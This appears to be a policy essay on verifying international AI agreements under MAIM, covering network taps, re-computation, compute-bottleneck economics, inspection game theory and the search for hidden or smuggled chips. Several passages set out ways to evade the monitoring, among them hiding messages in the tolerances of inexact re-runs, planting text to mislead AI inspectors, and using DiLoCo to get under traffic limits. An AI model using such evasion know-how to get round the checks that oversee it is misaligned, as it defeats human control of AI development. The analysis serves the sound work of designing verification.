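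Even the edge is not yet secure. Inexact re-runs have to tolerate small differences between the old and new outputs, and an owner could hide a message in those differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this leaves room for about 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of a word). At that rate, 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second would leak 40 million bits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Exact re-runs would prevent most of this leakage, which is why researchers have put so much effort into them.

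Taps inside the cluster would help with both problems. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that taps at the edge of a datacenter would cost less than 0.01% of its price, and taps inside it between 0.2% and 1.5%. That cost is modest, but traffic between the chips is so heavy that inspectors could probably record only random samples of it.

Inspectors also have to determine what the recorded work was for. Suppose an owner promises to use a cluster only for inference, which means running finished models and not training new ones. The owner could keep that promise while using an approved model to design better training methods, and the model's traffic would be text, like a customer service chatbot's. Cankaya's system overview treats the use of approved models for forbidden purposes as the hardest violation to detect. It suggests that AI agents inside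 the sealed facility could read and judge the records, which is close to what Hendrycks and colleagues proposed for MAIM. In one such scheme, Agentic Witnessing, the AI inspector reads private files and can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". An owner might still plant text in the files to mislead it.

So a successful check would prove that sampled work on known chips matched its description, but not that the work was harmless. It would not cover undeclared chips.

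### How far the technology has got

Cankaya and colleagues presented a design and feasibility study at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul. Nobody has yet built the device they describe, but they expect a small team of engineers to need a few months to demonstrate it. Many of the parts already exist, such as the programmable network taps that the German stock exchange uses to monitor trades.

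Two companies are testing parts of such a system on real hardware. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that combines network taps and re-computation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Amodo gives three examples of claims that an owner might one day prove, any of which could go in a certificate: that certain chips are doing only inference, that they are running a particular model which has passed agreed tests, or that a training run is using agreed code and data.

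The other pilot concentrates on trying to break the system. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project at a government-funded research institute, where the company is fitting monitoring equipment to two servers with 16 H100s between them. The equipment is supposed to establish where the chips are, how the institute is using them and which model they have loaded. The institute decides how to attack the equipment without showing Lucid the plan in advance, and the results will be public even if they are bad. That makes the pilot more informative than a company's test of its own product. But Lucid says that the system is not "treaty-grade", that nobody has worked out how to extend it to 100,000 chips, and that it provides no information about undeclared chips.

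Lucid also summarises Amodo's review of the field, which found good progress on the algorithms and much less on turning them into working systems. Work on securing the computers that would do the re-running was behind schedule, as was work on making sure that taps are correctly installed. Attempts to defeat the re-run check had not begun.

A cruder check may be ready sooner. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) measured only how much data passed between servers. Servers must keep exchanging model updates during training but need to communicate little during inference. On two servers with two older A100 chips each, training produced about a gigabyte of traffic a second, roughly 100,000 times as much as the ten kilobytes or so from inference. They then tried to evade the check with DiLoCo, a training method in which servers work separately for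 long periods before synchronising. This cut the traffic between servers from more than ten terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but they concluded that a strict limit would still work. They think the main threat to the check is further improvement in such methods. The check also would not detect an approved model doing research, because it only distinguishes training from inference.

Testers have also shown that they can examine a secret model without seeing its weights. According to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents are hidden from everyone outside. The enclave hid the test questions from Google and the weights from the institute, and both approved the code beforehand. But the two parties were cooperating.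 In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) thinks commercial enclaves are probably good enough for checking ordinary company models, but doubts that they would withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. For state secrets, he prefers a neutral datacenter that both governments oversee.

The most recent work suggests that Chinese and Western researchers can at least agree on how to describe the problem. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss how to turn broad goals into checkable claims. They distinguish oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, which they consider complementary. They also say that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that practical arrangements acceptable to both countries will need more research and testing.

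People could do some of the verification before the technical tools are ready. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors who could question employees and examine hardware by hand would already make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved training run. Baker and colleagues also want interviews and whistleblower protection, and agree that states could start with little preparation. They are less sure how well these measures would work, because that would depend on how many employees knew about a violation and how loyal they were.

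The timetable is a weakness of the whole approach. In 2025, Harack and colleagues spoke of five years of serious effort. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to prepare ways of pacing automated AI research. The Institute for Progress reads the letter as claiming that the companies are close to fully automating that research. If that is right, the first intelligence recursion could begin before inspectors have equipment that anyone has seriously tried to defeat. Baker's study of nuclear agreements, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, recommended building an incomplete system early, with the legal authority to close its gaps quickly when governments decide to. The pilots are a start on the equipment, but nobody has yet created the legal authority.

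### Why a bid for dominance should need many chips

Supporters of certifying chips can admit that small projects would escape and still think the method is good enough for deterrence. MAIM is meant to prevent a strategic monopoly, not every misuse of AI, and a state seeking a monopoly would need much more than a stolen model.

Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher. Every copy would need chips to run on and chips to test its ideas, because nobody can be sure a new training method works until someone has trained a model with it. To benefit from the research, the state would have to train each new generation of models and then run large numbers of them in its laboratories, factories or armed forces. Meanwhile, its rivals would be doing research with their own chips. Someone with a leaked model and a few dozen chips could do harm, but could not keep up with a rival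 that had the same model and 100,000 chips.

Better algorithms do not obviously change this. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish two effects of algorithmic progress. The access effect lets more people reach a given level of ability, while the performance effect lets everyone who already has compute do more with it. The owners of the most compute therefore tend to reach new abilities first, and stay ahead even as older abilities spread. If one state has 100 times as many chips as another and a new method makes all chips ten times as productive, the first state still has 100 times the productive capacity of the second.

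This reply is a good answer to the sceptics when the danger comes from one state being ahead of the others, because inspectors can concentrate on whoever has the most chips. It is a poor answer when a model is dangerous even if others have better ones, as with a model that can help design a pathogen. A certificate under MAIM might reasonably ignore that second kind of danger, but governments would still need another way to deal with it.

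The argument also assumes that the new method spreads. If the smaller state finds it first and keeps it secret, a tenfold gain cuts the larger state's lead from 100 to 1 to 10 to 1. A second such discovery would make the states equal. That would be unlikely if human researchers were doing the work at roughly the same speed everywhere. It is more likely if a small cluster could speed up research a great deal, which depends on the disputed question of how much compute AI research needs.

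### Whether AI research is short of compute

The dispute is over how much progress speeds up when a laboratory gets far more researchers but no more chips. It will hardly speed up if the new researchers mostly wait their turn to run experiments, but it may speed up enormously if they can make do with fewer experiments or ones that need less computing power.

Economists describe such cases with a production function. Let *C* be the compute available for experiments, *L* the amount of research labour, human or artificial, and *R* the rate of progress. In a simple version that gives both inputs equal weight,

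*R* = (½*C*^*ρ* + ½*L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*).

The number *ρ* measures how easily one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution is *σ* = 1/(1 − *ρ*). When *ρ* is above zero (and *σ* above one), enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. When *ρ* is below zero, compute limits *R*. As *L* goes to infinity, the term containing it approaches zero and *R* approaches *C* × (½)^(1/*ρ*).

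The table shows this limit for a large project whose speed starts at 1 and for a cluster with a hundredth of the project's compute, both with unlimited labour.

| *ρ* | *σ* | Top speed of the large project | Top speed of a cluster with 1% of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.02 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 5.7 | 0.06 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 | 0.3 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 | 10 |

If the parameter is −0.4, inspectors could safely ignore the small cluster, because even with unlimited AI researchers it would advance at only 6% of the large project's speed with its original staff. If it is −0.1, unlimited AI researchers could make the small cluster advance at ten times that speed. These figures exaggerate the danger, because AI researchers also need chips and a small cluster could not run an unlimited number of them. But the risk still depends heavily on a parameter that nobody has measured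 well.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure *σ* in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on staff and compute at four leading AI laboratories. Their basic model put *σ* well above one, which would mean that labour can replace compute. A second version, using the same data, allowed for the possibility that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. It put *σ* close to zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve very little without extra chips. The answer therefore depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Both estimates come from few laboratories and a short history, so it would be unwise to base a treaty on either.

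Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought argues in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that a shortage of compute probably would not stop AI research from accelerating, at least at first. He thinks estimates of *ρ* from other industries are a poor guide, since they imply that even unlimited numbers of brilliant researchers could make AI progress only a few times faster. Very capable researchers could choose their experiments better, learn more from each one and do more of their work at small scale. When they found a more efficient training method, they could also run more experiments on the same chips, so *C* in the equation above would grow without anybody buying more chips.

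However, some improvements may work only at large scale, in which case small experiments would give misleading results. A laboratory that has already made the easy savings will also find the next ones harder. Davidson accepts that compute may eventually become a bottleneck. The disagreement is about how far research could accelerate before then. To settle it, a laboratory would have to automate its research fully while keeping its supply of chips fixed, and none has yet done this.

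For inspectors, the dispute matters more for clusters that nobody records than for large, declared datacenters. If Davidson is right, counting the chips at a declared datacenter would not reveal that research had accelerated, because the number would stay the same. But inspectors could still see from the record of what the chips did that an AI system was designing and testing its successors, provided they could recognise such work. If compute is a tight bottleneck, a regime could leave clusters of a few thousand chips unrecorded with little risk. With a looser bottleneck, it could exempt only much smaller clusters, and inspectors would have many more buildings to visit.

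## The second reply: a risk of detection can deter without assurance

A second answer to the sceptics is that deterrence needs less reliable verification than they suppose. A government considering a forbidden project has to weigh what it would gain if the project went undetected against what it would lose if a rival found out in time. It may decide against the project even though inspectors could easily miss it. On this view, nobody has to prove that any project is harmless. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, accepts that perfect verification is impossible and asks only that cheating be detectable enough, and its consequences serious enough, to make compliance the rational choice. Nuclear safeguards rest on the same idea.

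### How high the risk has to be

Let *G* be what a state would gain from a forbidden project that nobody stopped, and *L* what it would lose if a rival discovered the project and stopped it in time. Both are relative to what the state would have had by complying. Let *p* be the chance that the rival succeeds. The expected value of cheating is (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*, which is negative when

*p* > *G*/(*G* + *L*).

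If the gain equals the loss, any chance of detection above 50% is enough to deter. The chance has to exceed 90% if the gain is nine times the loss, and 99% if the gain is 99 times the loss. If the loss is three times the gain, any chance above 25% is enough.

The chance *p* covers more than detection. Spies or inspectors have to notice the project, their government has to believe them and decide to act, and the sabotage has to work before the project is finished. If each of these three steps has an 80% chance of success once the previous one has succeeded, *p* is only 51%. Deterrence also depends on how the would-be cheat sees these quantities, so even an excellent method of detection won't deter a cheat who doesn't know about it.

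Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, starts with ticket inspections on Munich's public transport and then derives the same condition for arms control treaties. A passenger without a ticket saves the fare if no inspector comes and pays a fine if one does. Dodging the fare stops being worthwhile once the chance of an inspection exceeds the fare divided by the fine. With a fare of €3 and a fine of €60, that is 5%, so the transport company can leave about 95% of passengers unchecked and still give them all a reason to pay. Avenhaus found that Munich's real figures roughly fitted the formula, but the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost, probably partly because habitual fare dodgers had learned to recognise them.

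An AI project is a harder case than a bus ride, but a chance of detection that is high enough to deter can still fall far short of assurance. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that have agreed to pause advanced AI development. If one breaks out by secretly continuing and the other finds out in time, the other resumes its own work and the race restarts. In Gan's example, complying is worth 2.5 to each country, an unanswered breakout 3.2 and a race 1.0. So *G* is 0.7, *L* is 1.5, and a 32% chance of detection is enough to deter. At that level of monitoring, a breakout would succeed 68% of the time, but a country would have no reason to try one because it would lose about twice as much by failing as it would gain by succeeding.

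Assurance would require far more monitoring than deterrence. To reduce the chance of a successful breakout to 5%, the two countries would need nearly eight times as much monitoring as deterrence requires, and over four times the most that either would accept. Gan's payoffs are illustrative, and there is no evidence to base them on. But the example shows that an agreement can be worth keeping even when neither country could certify the other with any confidence.

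### Threats that leave something to chance

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling analyzed an uncertain threat that would hurt both sides if carried out. A rival who ignores the threat gains 1 if no punishment follows and loses *X* if it does. The threat works as long as the chance of punishment exceeds 1/(1 + *X*), which is the condition above with *G* = 1 and *L* = *X*.

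Schelling also argued that a threatener may do better to threaten a small chance of disaster than a certain one. A threat that succeeds doesn't have to be carried out, but a threat may fail because the threatener misjudged what the rival wants or because the rival never understood it. The threatener then suffers the harm too. If the rival stands to lose four times what it could gain, a threat with slightly more than a 20% chance of mutual harm is enough to deter it, and a mistake is much less likely to end in disaster than if the harm were certain. Schelling gave the example of threatening a one-in-twenty chance of general war. If the enemy goes ahead anyway, the odds are still nineteen to one against war.

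Such threats can also be easier to believe. Few people would expect a government to start an all-out war in response to a minor provocation, but a crisis might get out of hand without anyone choosing war. Schelling compared the American forces in Europe to a series of trip wires, each attached to a device that might or might not go off. The danger grew as the enemy advanced, and neither side fully controlled it.

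The steps from spying to open attack under MAIM resemble these trip wires. A government may doubt that its rival would bomb a datacenter and still worry about what could follow a corrupted training run. This partly answers Wildeford and Delaney, who argue that the target of sabotage could deter the saboteur in turn. They cite the American nuclear posture review of 2018, under which the United States might answer a damaging enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Schelling's mechanism can work even when both governments take this danger seriously, but the danger also gives the saboteur a reason to hold back. The condition on *p* cannot determine which government gives way first, because that will depend on how much each cares about the outcome.

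### Inspectors who cannot be everywhere

Schelling also thought that states might monitor arms agreements by sampling, so that each side learned enough to check compliance but not enough to plan a surprise attack. Game theorists studied how an inspector should use a limited number of visits. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) considered an inspector with a fixed number of inspections, fewer than the events or periods to be covered. The other side can count the visits and choose when to cheat.

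The inspector has to be unpredictable, as a small example shows. Suppose an agreement lasts two months and allows one inspection. A violation gains 1 if no inspector comes that month and loses 1 if one does. If the inspector always comes in the same month, the other is free for cheating. The best plan is to come in the first month with a probability of one third. Cheating at once then gains 1/3 on average (2/3 − 1/3). Waiting also gains 1/3 on average, because that is the chance that the inspector has already used the only visit.

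Counting visits helps a violator a good deal. When *G* equals *L* and six inspections are spread over twelve months, the violator can expect to gain about 18% of the prize by choosing the right moment, even though inspecting half the months looks like just enough. With three inspections, the figure is 55%. Both figures come from a general formula that *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel 2014) proves for games of this kind. They assume that inspectors can detect a violation only in the month when it happens. Inspectors who could check a datacenter's past records would do better.

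The inspector also benefits from committing to a plan publicly. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game*, noted that an inspector may announce the odds of an inspection in advance, whereas a state that has promised to comply can hardly announce that it will cheat. The inspector could use something like a roulette wheel to show that the odds are real. In von Stengel's extension of Maschler's game, the other side then complies while any inspections remain and cheats once they have run out. An AI agreement with a yearly inspection quota should therefore renew the quota before inspectors use their last visit.

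Later work also considered when detection happens. In *Compliance Quantified*, Avenhaus and Canty (1996) treat timeliness as a basic aim of verification, alongside deterrence and a probability of detection that is guaranteed however the violator behaves. *Timely inspection and deterrence* analyses agreements with a critical time, after which detection no longer serves the agreement's purpose. For an AI project, only discoveries made while sabotage can still stop the project count towards *p*. If monitors have a 10% chance of finding a project each month, they have a 72% chance of finding it within a year but only a 27% chance within three months.

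In Gan's model, the time available to detect a secret project shrinks even if both countries comply, because they keep adding chips during the pause and a secret project could use them to catch up with the leader faster. The follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start, 8.6 months a year later and 5.7 months after two years. To keep the chance of timely detection at 32%, the countries would have to pay for more and more monitoring. After about 19 months, the monitoring would cost more than the agreement was worth to them. Halving the price of monitoring would delay that point to about 32 months, and doubling it would rule out the agreement from the start.

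### Adding up weak methods

Several mediocre detection methods can together make a good one. Suppose three methods each have a 40% chance of exposing a forbidden project, and that they fail independently. All three would fail about 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), so the chance that at least one succeeds is 78%. By the condition above, each method alone would deter a state only if its gain were less than two thirds of its possible loss, while the three together would deter a state whose gain was up to three and a half times its possible loss.

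*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists methods that a regime might combine, including the study of public information, international search warrants, interviews backed by better lie detection, and sting operations that offer researchers or chip owners work on a fake covert project. Some of these should fail for different reasons, so a government that disguised a datacenter's electricity use might still be exposed by an engineer who accepted a sting operation's job offer.

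The calculation goes wrong when one act of concealment defeats every method at once. A state might put its project inside a closed military site, draw power from the site's own generators and recruit only people who already live there. Inspectors would have no address to search, no unusual power bill to notice and nobody to interview. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a state can hide a project this well, and that each method otherwise works 80% of the time. Each method would have a 40% chance of success overall, but the three together would succeed only about 50% of the time, and adding more methods would hardly help.

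Since the violator chooses how to hide, it will look for this kind of shared weakness. Dresher recognised the problem in 1962, warning that a state might tamper with the set of items from which inspectors draw their samples. In a regime that samples the work of declared chips, a secret datacenter would do this by keeping its chips out of the set. A new method is therefore most valuable if it can find what all the others miss, even if it isn't very reliable.

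### Vague red lines and small acts of sabotage

Hendrycks and Khoja defend MAIM along similar lines, without the algebra. They describe deterrence as influencing how a rival sees its risks, whether through a precise red line, deliberate ambiguity or continuing talks. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. Nobody has said exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja also point out that laws restrain people with deliberately loose words such as "reasonable". They accept that a line can be too vague, such as a threat to attack when "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) arrives.

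The comparison with the power grid is imperfect because a rival watching for an intelligence recursion might not know whether one had begun. If the grid failed, Washington would know at once, and only its response would be uncertain. A state can keep *p* high while being vague about how it will respond, but it cannot deter much if it would probably miss the event.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that if talks have not made clear what a state will tolerate, early acts of sabotage can. A minor attack shows that the attacker has found the project and is willing to act, so the rival should raise its estimate of *p*. The rival may then move money from research to protecting its datacenters. If it continues anyway, other states will have better evidence of its intentions before they consider anything more drastic. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that sabotage can deter even if nobody can prove who did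 it, but all of these effects require the rival to recognise that the damage was deliberate and not, for example, caused by a faulty cooling pump.

Hendrycks and Khoja give a different answer to critics who stress how little states can see. Arnold, in AI Frontiers, argued that sudden progress might take a rival by surprise, and Rehman and colleagues argued that a state might attack too early on poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that both could happen, but say the same is true of any race to superintelligence, since governments would spy on one another, fear the worst and consider attacking even if nobody had proposed MAIM. This is a fair reply to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it gives no reason to think detection is more likely, so it leaves open whether *p* is high enough for MAIM to work.

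### If the prize is lasting dominance

Most treaty violations have limited benefits, but MAIM has to deter a bid for a strategic monopoly, which a government might value more than almost anything it could lose. As *G* grows and *L* stays the same, the required chance of detection approaches 100%. Monitoring reliable enough to achieve that would amount to the assurance that this reply was supposed to make unnecessary. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, Abecassis argues that such high stakes would give states an extraordinary motive to take the risk.

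One answer is that the possible loss may grow along with the prize. In Gan's game, a country caught cheating ends up in a race, which raises the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 40%. A catastrophe would also destroy the cheater's share of the future. If the prize becomes ever larger and Gan's other numbers stay the same, the required chance of detection rises only towards 70%. But this assumes that each country expects half of the control over the future if both comply. A state that thinks it is losing is the hardest to deter because it has little to protect. If it expected only a tenth of the control, the required chance of detection would be about 96%.

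Whether a government starts a secret project also depends on what it believes about its rival. If it believes the rival is already cheating, it will expect to lose gradually by complying, so it will think it has more to gain and less to lose from a secret project of its own. A certificate that reassures one country about the other's project can therefore help deter it from starting a secret one.

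The condition on *p* leaves out risk aversion, which Abecassis mentions as a point in MAIM's favour. Governments are often cautious, and one that expected to lose a huge investment or start a war might give up a gamble that looked favourable on average. He adds that fear could have the opposite effect if leaders thought a crisis was coming or saw superintelligence as their only route to security. Risk aversion may therefore lower the required chance somewhat, but counting on it in a crisis would be a mistake.

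### Whether sabotage stops a project or only delays it

Rehman and colleagues, as quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, object that giving up an AI programme leaves a state essentially as badly off as having a rival destroy it, since it loses the programme either way. If so, *L* is close to zero, and even a 95% chance of sabotage would not deter a state that cared only about the outcome.

Abecassis doubts that sabotage would achieve even that much. He distinguishes deterrence by denial, which persuades a state that its project will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens to make it worse off even if the project succeeds. MAIM relies mainly on denial, and he thinks the available attacks would only delay a project. Developers who noticed sabotage of a training run could restart it from an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's enrichment programme, probably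 affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Operators could limit a similar attack on AI chips by cutting the power. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both countries but stopped neither. He admits that this is a small sample.

If a state can rebuild and try again, *L* is only the cost of one setback. Suppose the prize is worth ten times that cost. To deter the state, its rival needs a 91% chance of stopping each attempt. A rival with an 80% chance would probably stop the first attempt, but a state that tried three times would have a 49% chance of succeeding at least once.

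This assumes that every attempt is as easy to hide as the first. Von Stengel notes that in arms control an identified violator may come under much tighter surveillance, so later attempts should be riskier. Delay is also more damaging in a race. If a country is six months ahead and sabotage delays it by eight, it has lost its lead, provided its rival has kept working. Hendrycks and Khoja think states could block the supply of advanced AI hardware for months or years. They want MAIM to prevent destabilizing development only for some years, until states can move to a more verifiable arrangement. Repeated delays might achieve that, but they would not be enough against a project that needed only a few more weeks.

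States could increase *L* by threatening targets other than the project. Abecassis expects that MAIM would need such threats to be strong enough, but warns that they would make escalation more likely. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers such a regime stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can sabotage it. Better defences would make sabotage harder. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became highly resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of ballistic attack would remain, and the situation would become dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting their projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. A state that feared sabotage seems unlikely to agree unless it got something valuable in return.

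A leaked or hidden copy of a model makes deterrence harder. The owner can resume work from the copy after an attack, which reduces *L*, and can do so where inspectors are not watching, which reduces *p*. Suppose a state's gain equals its loss and it faces a 60% chance that its rival will stop the project. The threshold is then 50%, so the state has reason to comply. If a hidden copy cuts the loss to a third of its original size and the chance to 40%, the threshold rises to 75% and the state has reason to cheat. The owner would still need chips to use the copy, so an attack that destroyed most of its hardware could keep *L* high.

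But if the rival gets the copy, the owner's lead shrinks and so does *G*. A commenter defending MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's article suggested counting the theft of weights as sabotage. Theft might be one of the less violent ways to prevent a monopoly, but the rival would then have the dangerous model too.

### Threats before transparency

In practice, a state doesn't have to choose between complete ignorance and full transparency, because *p* can start low and rise. If it did have to choose, Abecassis's objection that threats and inspections each depend on the other would be decisive. Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to begin with the spying and sabotage that states can already carry out, and to develop into agreed verification as governments look for something safer. They think security at most AI laboratories is so lax that a capable state could already find out a great deal.

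An innocent state would also have its own reason to accept inspectors. If there were a 10% chance that a nervous rival would mistakenly wreck a $50 billion datacenter, removing that risk would be worth up to $5 billion to the owner. Once some states had accepted inspectors for this reason, others would find it harder to refuse without arousing suspicion.

Refusing inspection would still not prove guilt, because a state with a harmless project might turn inspectors away to protect its methods. Abecassis also warns that a state would have to examine any transparency won by threats extremely carefully before trusting it. His objection is therefore strongest where spying reveals little, because states would then have to aim their first threats at projects that might be innocent. Laboratories that tighten security against thieves will also shut out some of the spies on whom this first stage depends.

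## Whether hidden chips can be found in time

Inspectors can certify only the chips they know about. A state with enough undeclared chips could pass every inspection of its declared datacenters while running a forbidden project elsewhere. Certifying chips therefore works only if inspectors or spies can find hidden clusters before those clusters have done much computing.

How much a cluster can do follows from its size. At 40% of an H100's rated 10^15 FLOP per second, and with about 3.16 × 10^7 seconds in a year, *N* H100-equivalents perform about

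*N* × 1.26 × 10^22 FLOP

in a year. Developers who train with 8-bit numbers can roughly double this. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, gives the training compute of several well-known models, which puts the formula in perspective. A cluster of 100 H100-equivalents would take more than two and a half years to match DeepSeek-V3 (3.3 × 10^24 FLOP). A cluster of 1,000 would match GPT-4 (2.1 × 10^25) in 20 months, and one of 10,000 would match GPT-5 (6.6 × 10^25) in about six months. Better methods would shorten all of these times.

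### Why small sites are hard to see

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the Existential Risk Observatory divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three tasks. Inspectors have to stop monitored chips from doing forbidden work, make sure that new chips go to monitored sites, and find existing chips that nobody has declared. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for such agreements and found that most of the attention went to chips already monitored. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first.

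As smaller clusters become dangerous, hidden sites become harder to find, because a smaller site gives off weaker signals and resembles a larger number of ordinary buildings. Known chips don't become fundamentally harder to monitor, because inspectors watch every chip anyway and can insist on a shutdown as a last resort. New chips come from so few factories that governments could track them or even halt production.

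| H100-equivalents | Power draw | Cooling equipment | Compute in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 1.26 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, like those on hospitals and hotels | 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 1.26 × 10^24 FLOP |

A datacenter turns nearly all its electricity into heat, so its cooling equipment is the best clue visible from above. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents covers only about 2,000 square metres. Cooling towers would stand out there, because only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 43% of larger buildings. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents doesn't need towers, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container.

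Power records become less useful in the same way. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 datacenters worldwide draw more than 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 MW. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also use a lot of power around the clock, so even a 10 MW load doesn't show that a building contains AI chips.

A satellite image classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 fits this pattern. It found every datacenter above 10 MW in its sample and missed all the smaller ones, but the sample had only four of those, with capacities between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. A classifier that could find half of all small sites would miss all four about 6% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that a single open study can't establish the smallest site that intelligence agencies could find.

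These limits apply to sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could put 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. Power and cooling would be manageable, but repairs would be a serious problem. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run stopped unexpectedly about every three hours, and technicians cannot easily reach a sealed capsule under water. Construction would also attract attention because it would need large pressure vessels and some of the world's roughly 60 cable-laying ships. Teague and colleagues concluded that only a rich state would attempt it, and that underground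 or disguised sites on land were more likely.

### A million chips unaccounted for

Investigators can also use sales records to trace where the chips went. Koopmanschap and Barten use data from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in computing. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's approximately 20.2 million H100-equivalents to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this remainder, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

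Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of large datacenters covers the sites of only about 15% of the world's AI chips, though it wasn't meant to include small datacenters.

A million H100-equivalents could perform 1.26 × 10^28 FLOP in a year, or about 190 times the compute used to train GPT-5. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), Anthropic was using about 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to do all its research and training and serve its customers. If one state had secretly held all the missing chips, it would have had nearly as much compute as a leading AI company.

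There is no evidence that any state does. Many of the missing chips may belong to small companies that have no reason to announce their purchases, and some may not exist. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Changelog* recorded an error that had inflated the "Other" category, and the world total, by around a million H100-equivalents, which is as many as Koopmanschap and Barten think might be missing.

A count would have to be very accurate to rule out a large secret project. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents is 0.5% of a world total of 20 million, so inspectors could account for 99% of the world's chips and still miss two such clusters.

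Time would help inspectors if they could track all new chips, because a hidden stock of one million H100-equivalents would soon be a much smaller share of the world's compute. The compute sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI, and in the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom alone shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's AI chips. An agreement that froze chip production would remove this advantage, because the hidden share would stay the same.

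### Smuggling

American export controls have already tested whether governments can keep track of chips, and the results are poor. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, which would be roughly a third of China's compute. Indictments and investigative reporting point to nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents.

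Trade statistics also suggest smuggling. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, this gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of chips being smuggled through Malaysia.

Smuggling is only weak evidence of how well a state could hide a cluster from inspectors. The buyer of a smuggled chip may have installed it in an ordinary commercial datacenter that satellites can see. China's government also had no duty to enforce American export controls, whereas under an agreement it would have promised to declare those chips.

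Inspectors would probably start with an unreliable inventory. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the country's supply at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips that Chinese companies use remotely through the cloud, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. If China declared 2.8 million, American officials relying only on this estimate couldn't tell whether it had left out another million.

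Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) adds that states expecting an agreement might stockpile chips before it took effect, and might keep inspectors out of military datacenters. Even a state that had declared everything would then struggle to prove it. Barnett still thinks tracking is feasible today because most of the world's AI compute sits in relatively few large datacenters. Five American companies owned 71% of that compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

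### Training spread over many small sites

A developer could also keep every site small. Training normally happens in one cluster because the chips have to exchange updates after every step. With DiLoCo, the method that Sarbakysh and Moskvin used in their attempt to evade a traffic check, each site keeps its own copy of the model and trains it for many steps. The sites then exchange compressed summaries of their changes, average them and continue from the result. When volunteers trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, their computers trained separately for about 38 minutes between exchanges. An ordinary internet connection can be fast enough for this.

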